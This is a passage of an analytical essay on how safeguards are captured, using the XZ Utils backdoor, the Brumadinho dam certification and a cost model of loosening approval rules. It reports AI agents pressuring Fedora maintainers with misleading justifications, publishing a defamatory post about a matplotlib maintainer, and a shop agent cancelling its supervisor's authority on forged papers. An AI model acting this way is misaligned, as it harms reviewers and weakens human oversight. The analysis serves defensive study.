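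It is also unclear how much the complaints influenced Collin. He suggested a bigger role for Jia Tan in his first reply to Ens, before the harshest messages arrived. Jia Tan's months of useful work may have persuaded him more than the pressure did.

### Which checks failed, and who noticed

XZ Utils had several safeguards, and Jia Tan gained control or influence over most of them before adding the backdoor.

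| Safeguard | Whom it relied on at first | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Review of changes to the code | Collin | By December 2022 Jia Tan could add changes without his approval |
| Private bug reports | Collin | From November 2022 they went to Jia Tan as well |
| Google's automated testing | The people who received its reports | In March 2023 Jia Tan redirected the reports, and in July switched off testing of a feature the backdoor later used |
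| Publishing new versions | Collin | Jia Tan published them from March 2023 |
| Adoption by Linux distributors | Their own package maintainers | Jia Tan and other accounts urged them to update |

Most of these changes looked like routine maintenance by a helpful colleague, and some may have been innocent when Jia Tan made them. But together they made seemingly separate checks depend on the same person. The published version contained a malicious script that was missing from the public code. Maintainers routinely add other files when preparing a version for publication, so an extra script was not suspicious in itself.

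In early March, an automated tool that looks for memory errors began reporting problems at the point where the backdoor started. The attacker, Jia Tan, was also the person who explained the tool's warnings to everyone else. Jia Tan announced a false fix, then quietly corrected the backdoor so that the errors would stop.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer with no role in reviewing XZ Utils, found the backdoor because a program on his computer was using more processing power than he expected. He told Debian privately on March 28, 2024, and warned the public the next day, 34 days after version 5.6.0 came out. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora.

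Freund could trace the problem because anyone could read the code, an advantage of open-source software. But no rule required him to look, and one lucky discovery is little evidence of how often such takeovers succeed. Securelist reports that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, had identified similar attempts on other projects.

### The certificate for the Brumadinho dam

Jia Tan became the reviewer, but an existing reviewer can also gradually come to serve the party under review. Investigators in Brazil have examined whether this happened to the engineers who certified a dam near the town of Brumadinho.

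The Brumadinho dam, which held waste from an iron mine owned by the Brazilian mining company Vale, collapsed on January 25, 2019, killing 270 people. Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026) explains that some counts give 272 because they include two unborn babies. In June 2018, a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had declared the dam stable. Brazilian rules required such a declaration, but Vale hired the firm that made it.

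The dispute is about the dam's *safety factor*, the ratio of the forces holding a dam in place to the forces pushing it towards failure. Any value above 1 means the dam is stable for the moment, but engineers want a margin. Recognized minimums range from 1.1 to 1.6, depending on the circumstances, according to the *Relatório Final* (final report) of a case that Brazil's federal comptroller, the Controladoria-Geral da União, brought against Vale.

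Câmara dos Deputados' *Rompimento da Barragem de Brumadinho* (2019), the report of a congressional inquiry, reconstructs how the certifiers reached their decision. A consulting firm put the safety factor at 1.3 in 2016. The next year an engineer at another firm, Potamos, rejected the laboratory tests behind that figure and calculated 1.06. TÜV SÜD, the certifier, calculated 1.09.

On May 13, 2018, Makoto Namba, an engineer at TÜV SÜD, emailed colleagues that the dam would probably fall short of the required 1.3. He wrote that, strictly speaking, they could not sign the declaration, and that without it the mine would have to stop work immediately. Two days later he predicted that Vale would push them against the wall and ask whether they would sign if the dam did not pass. A colleague feared that Vale would use another contract as "blackmail", though he later acknowledged that the two companies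 had signed that contract before the declaration.

TÜV SÜD signed on June 8, with reservations about precautions Vale should take. One witness said the firm had lowered the required minimum to 1.05. He had heard secondhand that Namba's reason was that the dam would not pass otherwise.

The inquiry concluded that TÜV SÜD had given in to pressure and colluded with Vale. A Vale manager denied applying pressure and said he had asked about the declaration only because the legal deadline was near. Months earlier, Namba had taken a similar question from him as "subtle" pressure. Both accounts may be sincere, since a firm that wants more work from a large client can take a question about a deadline as a threat.

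The comptroller's report found that both Vale and TÜV SÜD knew best practice did not support declaring the dam stable at a safety factor of 1.09. It also treated Vale's replacement of its previous auditor, Tractebel, as a sign of fraud. Vale replied that it had agreed on the change with Tractebel and that the Brazilian standard let the auditor set the minimum safety factor. Vale also argued that TÜV SÜD would have earned more by refusing to declare the dam stable, because closing the dam would have created extra work. That argument is weak if Vale could have given the extra work to someone else.

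Brazilian rules had recently added a second signature to the declaration, from a representative of the dam's owner. This may make the owner easier to hold responsible, but it does not add an independent opinion.

The case could be collusion or co-option. The engineers colluded if they signed a declaration they knew to be false, but if they had persuaded themselves that a smaller margin was acceptable, Vale had co-opted them, whether or not it meant to. The emails show that they knew the dam would fall short of 1.3, but not what they believed by the time they signed.

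### What the courts have decided so far

The comptroller's report covered only whether the declaration was fraudulent, not whether it contributed to the collapse. Vale was fined 86 million reais (about $17 million) in 2022, and one of Brazil's highest courts has upheld the fine, according to Mining Magazine.

No criminal court has yet decided whether Vale improperly pressured its certifier. Hearings in the Brazilian criminal case began in February 2026, according to a *Q&A* by ECCHR, a human rights group that supports the victims. The defendants include Vale, TÜV SÜD's Brazilian unit and employees of both. In April a higher court revived the case against Vale's former chief executive, which a lower court had dismissed for lack of evidence, according to Agência Brasil (2026). Hearings are due to run until May 2027, and the judge may then send the case to a jury, Agência Brasil reported in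 January.

About 1,500 claimants are seeking some €600 million from TÜV SÜD's German parent company in a Munich court, where engineers began testifying on December 2, 2026. TÜV SÜD has consistently denied the claims and says the declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time (Knauth, *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien*, 2026). The court still has to decide whether the parent company is responsible for what happened in Brazil, and in late November it was waiting for technical reports (KNA, *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter*, 2026).

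Munich prosecutors have been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 on suspicion of negligent homicide. ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* says that they had not filed charges by December 1, 2026, and have until January 2029 to do so.

### Three routes to regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry co-opts the public agency that oversees it. The best-known version of the idea comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose relaxing a rule saves one company $10 million and costs five million people $4 each. The public loses $20 million, twice what the company gains. But the company can afford lobbyists, and hardly anyone will spend a day at a hearing to save $4.

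The most familiar cause of capture is material interest. An official may hope for a job in the industry, or an agency may fear that the industry's political allies will cut its budget. Officials can also come to share the industry's outlook without gaining anything, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls *cultural capture*. An inspector who trained with a company's engineers and talks to them every week may start to find the engineers' worries reasonable and the public's worries naive.

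Officials with no interest in a company or sympathy for it can still depend on it for information. Brazil's mining agency ranked dams for inspection partly by using declarations from their owners. Vale argued that the declaration was only one of 21 items in the ranking, but the comptroller replied that it could still affect a dam's position. Vale also did not tell the agency about an incident in June 2018, when workers were drilling drains into a Vale dam. The comptroller says Vale considered the incident serious, while Vale says it was isolated, quickly controlled and not subject to mandatory reporting.

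These routes need different remedies. A ban on taking industry jobs may reduce an inspector's material interest in pleasing a company, but it doesn't help an inspector who has only the company's data. She needs her own measurements and time to study them. Moving inspectors between companies may weaken the outlook they come to share with the people they inspect, unless the whole profession shares it.

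### What would prove capture

A decision that the industry liked is not enough to show that it captured the regulator, though people often allege capture on that basis. The regulator may have lacked money or legal powers, or the industry may have been right. A disaster does not prove capture either, since honest engineers can misjudge a dam.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has proposed a stricter test for claims of capture. Anyone making such a claim should first give a defensible account of what the public interest required. They should then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, that the industry deliberately sought this change, and that its efforts explain a good part of it.

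Emails and meeting records can help show intent, but comparisons are better at showing cause. A researcher could check whether an official became more lenient after an industry job offer or treated similar companies differently. The Gujarat experiment provided an even stronger comparison by changing how randomly chosen plants got their auditors.

For TÜV SÜD, the Brumadinho certifier, we have a benchmark, evidence that the company relaxed it, and emails from the time about what Vale would want. It would help to know whether TÜV SÜD applied the same margin to less important clients' dams. The evidence described here suggests that the mining agency depended on Vale for information, but not that it wanted to favor Vale.

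### Making co-option harder

None of the remedies for co-option is supported by a trial like the one in Gujarat. The case for them rests on reasoning and a few known incidents, and others may have gone unnoticed.

Appointing more than one maintainer helps a project only if they have to act together. XZ Utils had two maintainers when the backdoor came out, and either could publish a version alone. If each of two maintainers has an independent 2% chance of being an impostor, the chance that a version could be published without an honest maintainer's approval is about 4% when either can publish alone and 0.04% when both must approve.

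| Rule for publishing a new version | Chance that impostors can publish alone |
|---|---|
| One maintainer | 2% |
| Two maintainers, either can publish | 4% |
| Two maintainers, both must approve | 0.04% |
| Three maintainers, any two must approve | 0.12% |

Adding a maintainer who can act alone doubles the risk. Requiring approval from two of three maintainers is slightly less secure than requiring it from two of two, but work can continue when one person is ill.

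It also matters who appoints reviewers, because the calculation fails if one impostor can bring in another. Collin decided alone whom to appoint, with advice from accounts that were probably fake. A project could require someone outside it to approve new reviewers, and disregard support from people with no history elsewhere. The same rule should cover less visible transfers of power, such as changing who receives bug reports. These requirements would make it harder for honest newcomers who prefer to stay anonymous. For dams, a regulator could assign the certifier instead of letting the mine owner choose, as Gujarat did with its auditors.

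Granting authority slowly increases the effort an attack takes, though an AI agent that could easily build up a contributor's reputation would reduce it. But delay alone would not have stopped Jia Tan, who spent about 14 months earning direct access to the code and another 14 before adding the backdoor. Granting powers separately helps more, because a person who can change the code then can't also publish it or control the bug reports.

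Users can also limit what any one maintainer can hide. After Freund's discovery, Arch Linux, another version of Linux, switched to building XZ Utils directly from the public code repository. This avoids the script hidden in the packaged release, but someone still has to examine the repository, where Jia Tan had disguised part of the backdoor as test files.

That takes time, which Collin did not have. His workload made the complaints persuasive and a capable volunteer hard to turn down. Companies that rely on such software could pay for a second reviewer or lend one of their own staff, so that an exhausted maintainer need not depend on whichever stranger offers to help. The maintainer would still need a say in who is chosen, because a company that supplies the reviewer could use the position to favor its own changes.

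## Whether AI persuaders would target the procedure rather than the decision

The attacker behind the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining control of the checks on XZ Utils. A less patient attacker might have submitted one malicious change and hoped the maintainer would miss it. An AI agent that wants a series of bad requests approved can likewise argue for each one under the existing rule, or it can first get the rule changed, suspended or applied by someone more sympathetic.

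Whether an AI persuader would do better targeting the procedure or the decision depends on its persuasive skill, how much effort each route takes, how often each works and how many approvals the requester wants. A program that can talk a reviewer into almost anything would gain little by weakening the procedure.

### When loosening a rule pays

Suppose that each attempt to win a single approval takes the requester 1 unit of effort and succeeds 5% of the time. The requester then needs an average of 20 attempts, or 20 units of effort, to win one approval.

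Loosening the rule takes a longer campaign. Suppose that each attempt costs 30 and succeeds 10% of the time, so the requester spends 300 on average before the organization gives way. After that, requests still cost 1 each, but 80% of them pass, so each success costs only 1.25. The total cost of *N* successes is

under the existing rule: 20 × *N*

loosening the rule first: 300 + 1.25 × *N*

The two totals are equal at *N* = 16. A fraudster who wants three payments should leave the rule alone, since loosening it first would take 304 instead of 60. For 100 payments, loosening it first would take 425 instead of 2,000.

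If AI cuts the resources needed for every kind of attempt to a tenth, the break-even point stays at 16, because both totals shrink in proportion. But the requester's choice can still change. With a budget of 100, the requester could originally get five successes under the existing rule and didn't have enough to loosen it. After the reduction, the same budget yields 50 successes under the existing rule, or 560 if the requester loosens it first.

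The table below changes one assumption at a time. All the figures are illustrative.

| Situation | Cost per success under the rule | Cost of loosening it | Cost per success afterwards | Successes needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 20 | 300 | 1.25 | 16 |
| Half of all failed attempts to loosen the rule expose the requester, at a cost of 100 each | 20 | 750 | 1.25 | 40 |
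| Every rejected request costs 1 extra, for example to set up a new account | 39 | 300 | 1.5 | 8 |
| A tired reviewer already passes 20% of bad requests | 5 | 300 | 1.25 | 80 |
| An urgency exception already passes 40% | 2.5 | 300 | 1.25 | 240 |
| A reviewer already passes 86% | 1.16 | 300 | 1.25 | Never |
| A temporary suspension costs 3 per attempt instead of 30 | 20 | 30 | 1.25 | 1.6 |

Detection can push a requester toward either single decisions or the rule itself. Single requests become more attractive if the organization punishes people who campaign against its rules. Punishing rejected requests gives the requester more reason to target the rule, because a strict rule produces many rejections.

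Attackers gain nothing by loosening a rule if tired reviewers already approve more than the loosened rule would allow. The professional testers who approved about 86% of the dangerous commands planted among a coding agent's prompts were more lenient than the loosened rule in this example. An organization that eliminates approval fatigue or closes its urgency exception therefore gives attackers a stronger reason to target the rule itself.

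The organization can also restore the rule. In the basic example, the 16 successes needed to break even take about 20 requests, so loosening the rule loses money if the organization restores it before then. If the organization restores it as soon as it discovers one bad approval, loosening is profitable only when the chance of discovering any given bad approval is below 1 in 16, or about 6%.

Short suspensions are harder to defend against. In the last row, a suspension is worth the effort if it lasts for more than two requests. An organization that guards its written rules closely but lets a manager waive them for an afternoon may have overlooked the greater risk.

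Trying to loosen the rule is also risky for the attacker. Ten attempts cost 300, and there is a 35% chance that all ten fail. An attacker who can try only once or twice may prefer to seek single approvals, even when loosening the rule is better on average.

### Persistent replies at Fedora

Three cases from 2026 show AI agents pressuring the volunteers who review open-source software. In each case, the agent's conduct is easier to establish than its operator's instructions, and neither is enough to establish intent.

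In May, Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for the Linux version Fedora, noticed an account that had been handling bug reports strangely. According to *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), a report by the Linux news site LWN, an AI agent had assigned dozens of bugs to the account and closed others with comments that repeated the original complaint or only sounded plausible.

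The agent had also submitted a change to Anaconda, Fedora's installer. It described the change as a fix for a bug that made installation fail, but the code seemed to have nothing to do with that bug. When a maintainer objected, the agent replied with justifications that, in Williamson's words, "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix". According to It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc*, two related changes went out in a new version of the installer before the team reversed them.

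The account's owner said that someone had stolen his login details and denied running the agent. The account had a genuine history going back to at least 2016. But Williamson noticed that the owner's new messages did not read like his old ones, and that the GitHub account he now said was his was an hour old. Williamson thought the person writing might be the owner telling the truth, the owner lying about having run the agent all along, or an impostor who still controlled the account. Williamson found nothing that looked outright malicious.

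In the Anaconda case, the agent targeted a decision. A maintainer still had to approve each change, and the agent obtained an approval. Its conduct in the bug tracker came closer to getting round a procedure, because Fedora expects bugs to be assigned to someone who can fix them in Fedora. But the agent did not persuade anyone to relax that expectation. The account had permission to reassign and close bugs, and Fedora later removed that permission.

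"Overwhelmed" is also Williamson's word, not the maintainer's. Martin Kolman, who works on the installer, recalled what had looked like an eager newcomer, whose replies were a bit odd but plausible and who did not argue or ignore questions. The maintainer may therefore have been convinced rather than worn out. Kolman added that the early stage of an attack like the one on XZ Utils could look very similar. That resemblance is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that anyone had planned an attack.

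Fedora's policy on AI-assisted work makes the human contributor accountable. As It's FOSS points out, the policy could not have worked as intended if the agent was using a stolen account.

### A public attack on a maintainer at matplotlib

Matplotlib is a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Its maintainers, tired of low-quality AI submissions, had required any new code to involve a human who understands the changes. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed a submission from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun under this rule.

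The agent then published a blog post that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting a "little fiefdom", and called on projects to judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it. Shambaugh quotes the post at length in his first account of the episode, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent had searched for personal information about him and presented invented details as facts. It apologized the next day, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*.

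Of the three agents, this one came closest to attacking a procedure, because it publicly disputed the rule and put pressure on the person who enforced it. The maintainers kept the rule and did not accept the code, which they later judged too fragile to be worth adding anyway. But Shambaugh estimated in his follow-up, *More Things Have Happened*, that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

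The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward*, the operator says they set up the agent as a social experiment and told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported comments from maintainers, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it went out, and says the only later guidance was to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the post.

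The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right, but it did not mention matplotlib's rule or include any instruction to attack anyone. The operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared, and the agent could edit the file.

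Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are one man's estimates, and the operator's account is impossible to verify. Willison (2026) thought the post looked like something such an agent might produce by itself, but noted that an operator could also easily prompt one to do it.

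Even if the operator's account is true, the agent may not have set out to weaken the rule. It published the post after its code was rejected, and a general complaint about gatekeeping may have been the most readily available argument for getting that code accepted. One failure is also weak evidence of how well such attacks work. In the basic example above, trying to loosen the rule can still be worthwhile even though nine attempts out of ten fail.

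### Credentials from 103 submissions

An agent using the name Kai Gritun made 103 code submissions to projects in two weeks and cited the accepted ones as credentials.

Each submission was an ordinary request for one approval. The credentials matter because a good record can persuade a project to trust a contributor more, or even make them a reviewer. Jia Tan worked on XZ Utils for about 14 months before gaining direct access to the code. A fast agent would have a large advantage in a project that grants such access after a set number of accepted changes rather than a set time.

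But people looking for work also list past successes. Neither the number of submissions nor the use of accepted ones as credentials shows what the operator had asked for, or whether anyone meant to gain control over a project's checks. A request for the power to approve code would be stronger evidence of that intent, especially if it came with pressure on the existing maintainer.

### What the persuasion experiments measured

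These cases do not show how persuasive AI is in general. Several large experiments have measured that, but mostly through people's opinions or quiz answers.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 19 AI models try to change British adults' views on 707 political issues. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), human and AI persuaders tried to steer quiz takers towards right or wrong answers. The human persuaders and the quiz takers could both earn money for success.

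Two studies looked at actions as well as opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a conversation with AI would lead people to sign a real petition. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers.

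| Study | People persuaded or tested | Outcome | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | Agreement with a political statement | A shift of 10.6 points out of 100 with the most effective prompt |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | 1,242, including human persuaders | Choosing the answer the persuader promoted | 67.5% with AI, 59.9% with a human |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, April 2026 | 14,779 | Signing a petition | Up 12.8 points in one experiment and 19.7 in another |
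| Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026 | 6,923 | Agreement with a policy statement | AI's effect was 4.6 points larger than the elite debaters' |

In the June study, AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who talked to AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who talked to a canvasser.

An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The results varied with the model, the subject and the form of the conversation. The June 2026 study is better evidence about capable AI because it used newer models and tested them against people with proven skill and large cash incentives.

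No participant in these experiments was asked to break a rule. A quiz taker who follows bad advice loses a small reward, while a clerk who skips a required callback breaks a rule she knows and may lose her job.

Opinions also predict actions poorly. Across the 15 versions of the AI in the April 2026 study, the correlation between how much a version changed people's opinions and how many signatures it got was close to zero. The effect on signing came mainly from people who already supported the cause. By analogy, a persuader might have most success with a reviewer who already thinks the callback is a waste of time and needs only a little encouragement to skip it. However, signing a petition takes little effort and carries little risk, so even this study is weak evidence about actions that could lose someone their job.

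The opinion experiments are better evidence about attempts to change a rule than about attempts to get someone to break it. A manager who wonders whether the second signature is worth the delay is forming an opinion about a policy, much as the participants were. If AI can shift opinions on national policy in a conversation of about 14 minutes, it could plausibly shift opinions on a payment limit too.

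But the effects fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to one model remained after a month. In the June 2026 study, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up five to ten months later. A committee that hears the arguments in January and votes in June would therefore be much less affected, unless the persuader kept talking to its members. If it votes the same day, the new rule will remain even after the members' opinions drift back.

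The June study also suggests that AI's advantage comes from the length and speed of its replies. They averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached against it. An organization could therefore limit how much anyone may submit in a debate about its rules. Members could still be swayed under such a limit, because the coached debaters moved people's opinions by almost 10 points.

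In the 2025 study, the methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. Participants in the June study largely could not tell false claims from true ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion. To find out whether a safeguard delays payments by three days, a committee needs to check its own records, because a false claim can sound as convincing as a true one.

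### Forged board papers in a newsroom

In late 2025, people attacked an AI manager's procedure. An AI agent named Claudius ran a small shop that Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had installed in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Claudius ordered stock, set prices and dealt with staff by chat. The newspaper's Joanna Stern described the results in an article republished by To Vima, a Greek news site.

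Staff began by haggling. After more than 140 messages, one reporter convinced Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, and Claudius announced a giveaway that was supposed to last a day. A colleague then made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, told Claudius it was breaking the rule, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero, and the shop was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

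Anthropic introduced a newer model and a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive and supervise Claudius. For a while, Claudius rejected price cuts and special requests. The reporter who had spent 140 messages on the Soviet story then produced a forged company charter and minutes of a board meeting that never happened. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's "approval authorities" and all profit-making sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour. Seymour eventually accepted it, and everything was free again.

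The sequence fits the break-even model well. When the shop's managers were giving items away one at a time, staff had little need to attack the rules. Once the managers became strict, a forged suspension of the rules was worth more than another round of haggling, because one success covered the entire stock.

The case is weaker evidence about how people or AI agents would behave elsewhere. Anthropic had set up the shop as a test, the journalists were enjoying themselves, and nobody risked a penalty for forgery. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius had lost track of its goals as its conversation history filled up. Anthropic also said the model had fewer protections than the models it offers customers.

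The managers also had no independent way to check the papers. A callback to Andon Labs would have exposed the forgery. The second agent was a weak check because it got the news from the first.

### Why a persuader might choose the procedure

Targeting the procedure is attractive mainly because one success covers many decisions. It also reduces the requester's exposure. In the basic example, winning 100 approvals under a strict rule takes about 2,000 requests to a reviewer, any of which might arouse suspicion. After loosening the rule, the requester needs only about 125 more requests, and most of them look routine under the new rule.

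Changes to a procedure can also look too dull to examine. A $400,000 payment to a new supplier attracts attention because of its size, but a proposal to change who receives bug reports does not. At XZ Utils, the transfer of such routine tasks caused no alarm. A persuader could also submit a report that lists every delay a safeguard causes but none of the frauds it prevents. Even if every sentence were accurate, the report might lead the company to drop a rule it needs.

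An AI agent can also persist far longer than a human one. It can answer every objection at any hour, return to a proposal each month, and approach many organizations at once, while reviewers' time remains limited. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that popular projects used to receive two or three bug reports a week and that some now get hundreds at once. If each report takes two to eight hours of unpaid work, 100 reports take 200 to 800 hours. Maintainers under that much pressure have good reason to want a simpler procedure.

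So far, however, some projects have responded by tightening their rules. Matplotlib required human involvement. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, closed its bug bounty program after estimating that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate. He reopened submissions a month later without the rewards. Flooding reviewers may therefore backfire on someone who wants looser rules, unless they also offer to take over some of the work, as Jia Tan did.

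Repeated attempts at persuasion also have limits. In the quiz experiment, AI started about 13 points ahead of human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point with each question. After quiz takers saw through an attempt to mislead them, they followed the AI's advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Human persuaders saw no such drop. An agent that returns to the same committee every month may therefore become less convincing, though it could try again under another name if nobody checks who is behind it.

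### Why single decisions may remain the easier target

Attackers can already exploit many organizations easily without changing a rule. Criminals have obtained customer data by claiming an existing urgency exception, and large payments by imitating executives with deepfakes. In the basic example, an existing exception that passes 40% of bad requests raises the break-even point for weakening the procedure from 16 successes to 240, and few fraudsters will want that many approvals from one company.

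Attacking a rule can also draw attention. The agent at matplotlib attacked one in public and ended up with news coverage, an apology and no accepted code. The agent at Fedora argued patiently for a single change and got it merged. These cases suggest that arguing quietly over one decision can succeed when openly fighting the rule fails, although two cases cannot establish a pattern and the matplotlib agent was not subtle.

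Formal rule changes also leave a record, take time and usually need several people's consent. Suppose two people must agree to loosen the rule, and each independently has a 10% chance of giving way. The chance of success falls to 1%, the average cost of loosening the rule rises from 300 to 3,000, and the requester needs 160 successes to break even. If both people rely on the same report from the requester, and their judgments have the 20% dependence used in the first section, the chance that both give way rises to 2.8% and the break-even point falls to about 57 successes.

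These protections apply to the written rule, which an attacker may never need to change. A manager may tell staff, without a vote or a record, to skip the second signature until the end of the month. The newsroom shop had no formal process for suspending its managers' authority, so a convincing document was enough to suspend it. Being able to reverse a change also helps little if nobody notices its effects. A company that loses money on one payment in 10,000 may take years to connect the loss with the missing signature.

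A persuader has the most reason to target the rule rather than a single decision when the reviewer is strict, the requester wants many approvals, and one person can suspend the rule. Small open-source projects often meet the last condition, because the only maintainer both sets and applies the rules. Large companies have stronger formal safeguards, but they can meet it too if a busy manager has the power to grant waivers.

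None of these experiments or cases shows that an AI agent has compared the two routes and chosen to target the procedure. But an agent that tries many approaches and repeats whatever works could weaken a procedure without planning to, particularly if its operator rewards accepted requests and never asks how the agent got them accepted. This prediction is based on how such an agent would operate, and nobody has yet tested it on a working organization's rules.

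Making every rule slow to change would protect safeguards from persuaders, but it would also delay fixes. After the XZ Utils attack in 2024, Fedora's contributors discussed making multifactor authentication compulsory. According to It's FOSS, the only result was a recommendation for some of the most trusted contributors, and the debate resumed in 2026 after the agent's activity came to light. An organization can avoid this problem by making checks easier to add than to remove. One person could be allowed to add a check immediately, while removing one would require two people, a waiting period and evidence from a source other than the proposer.
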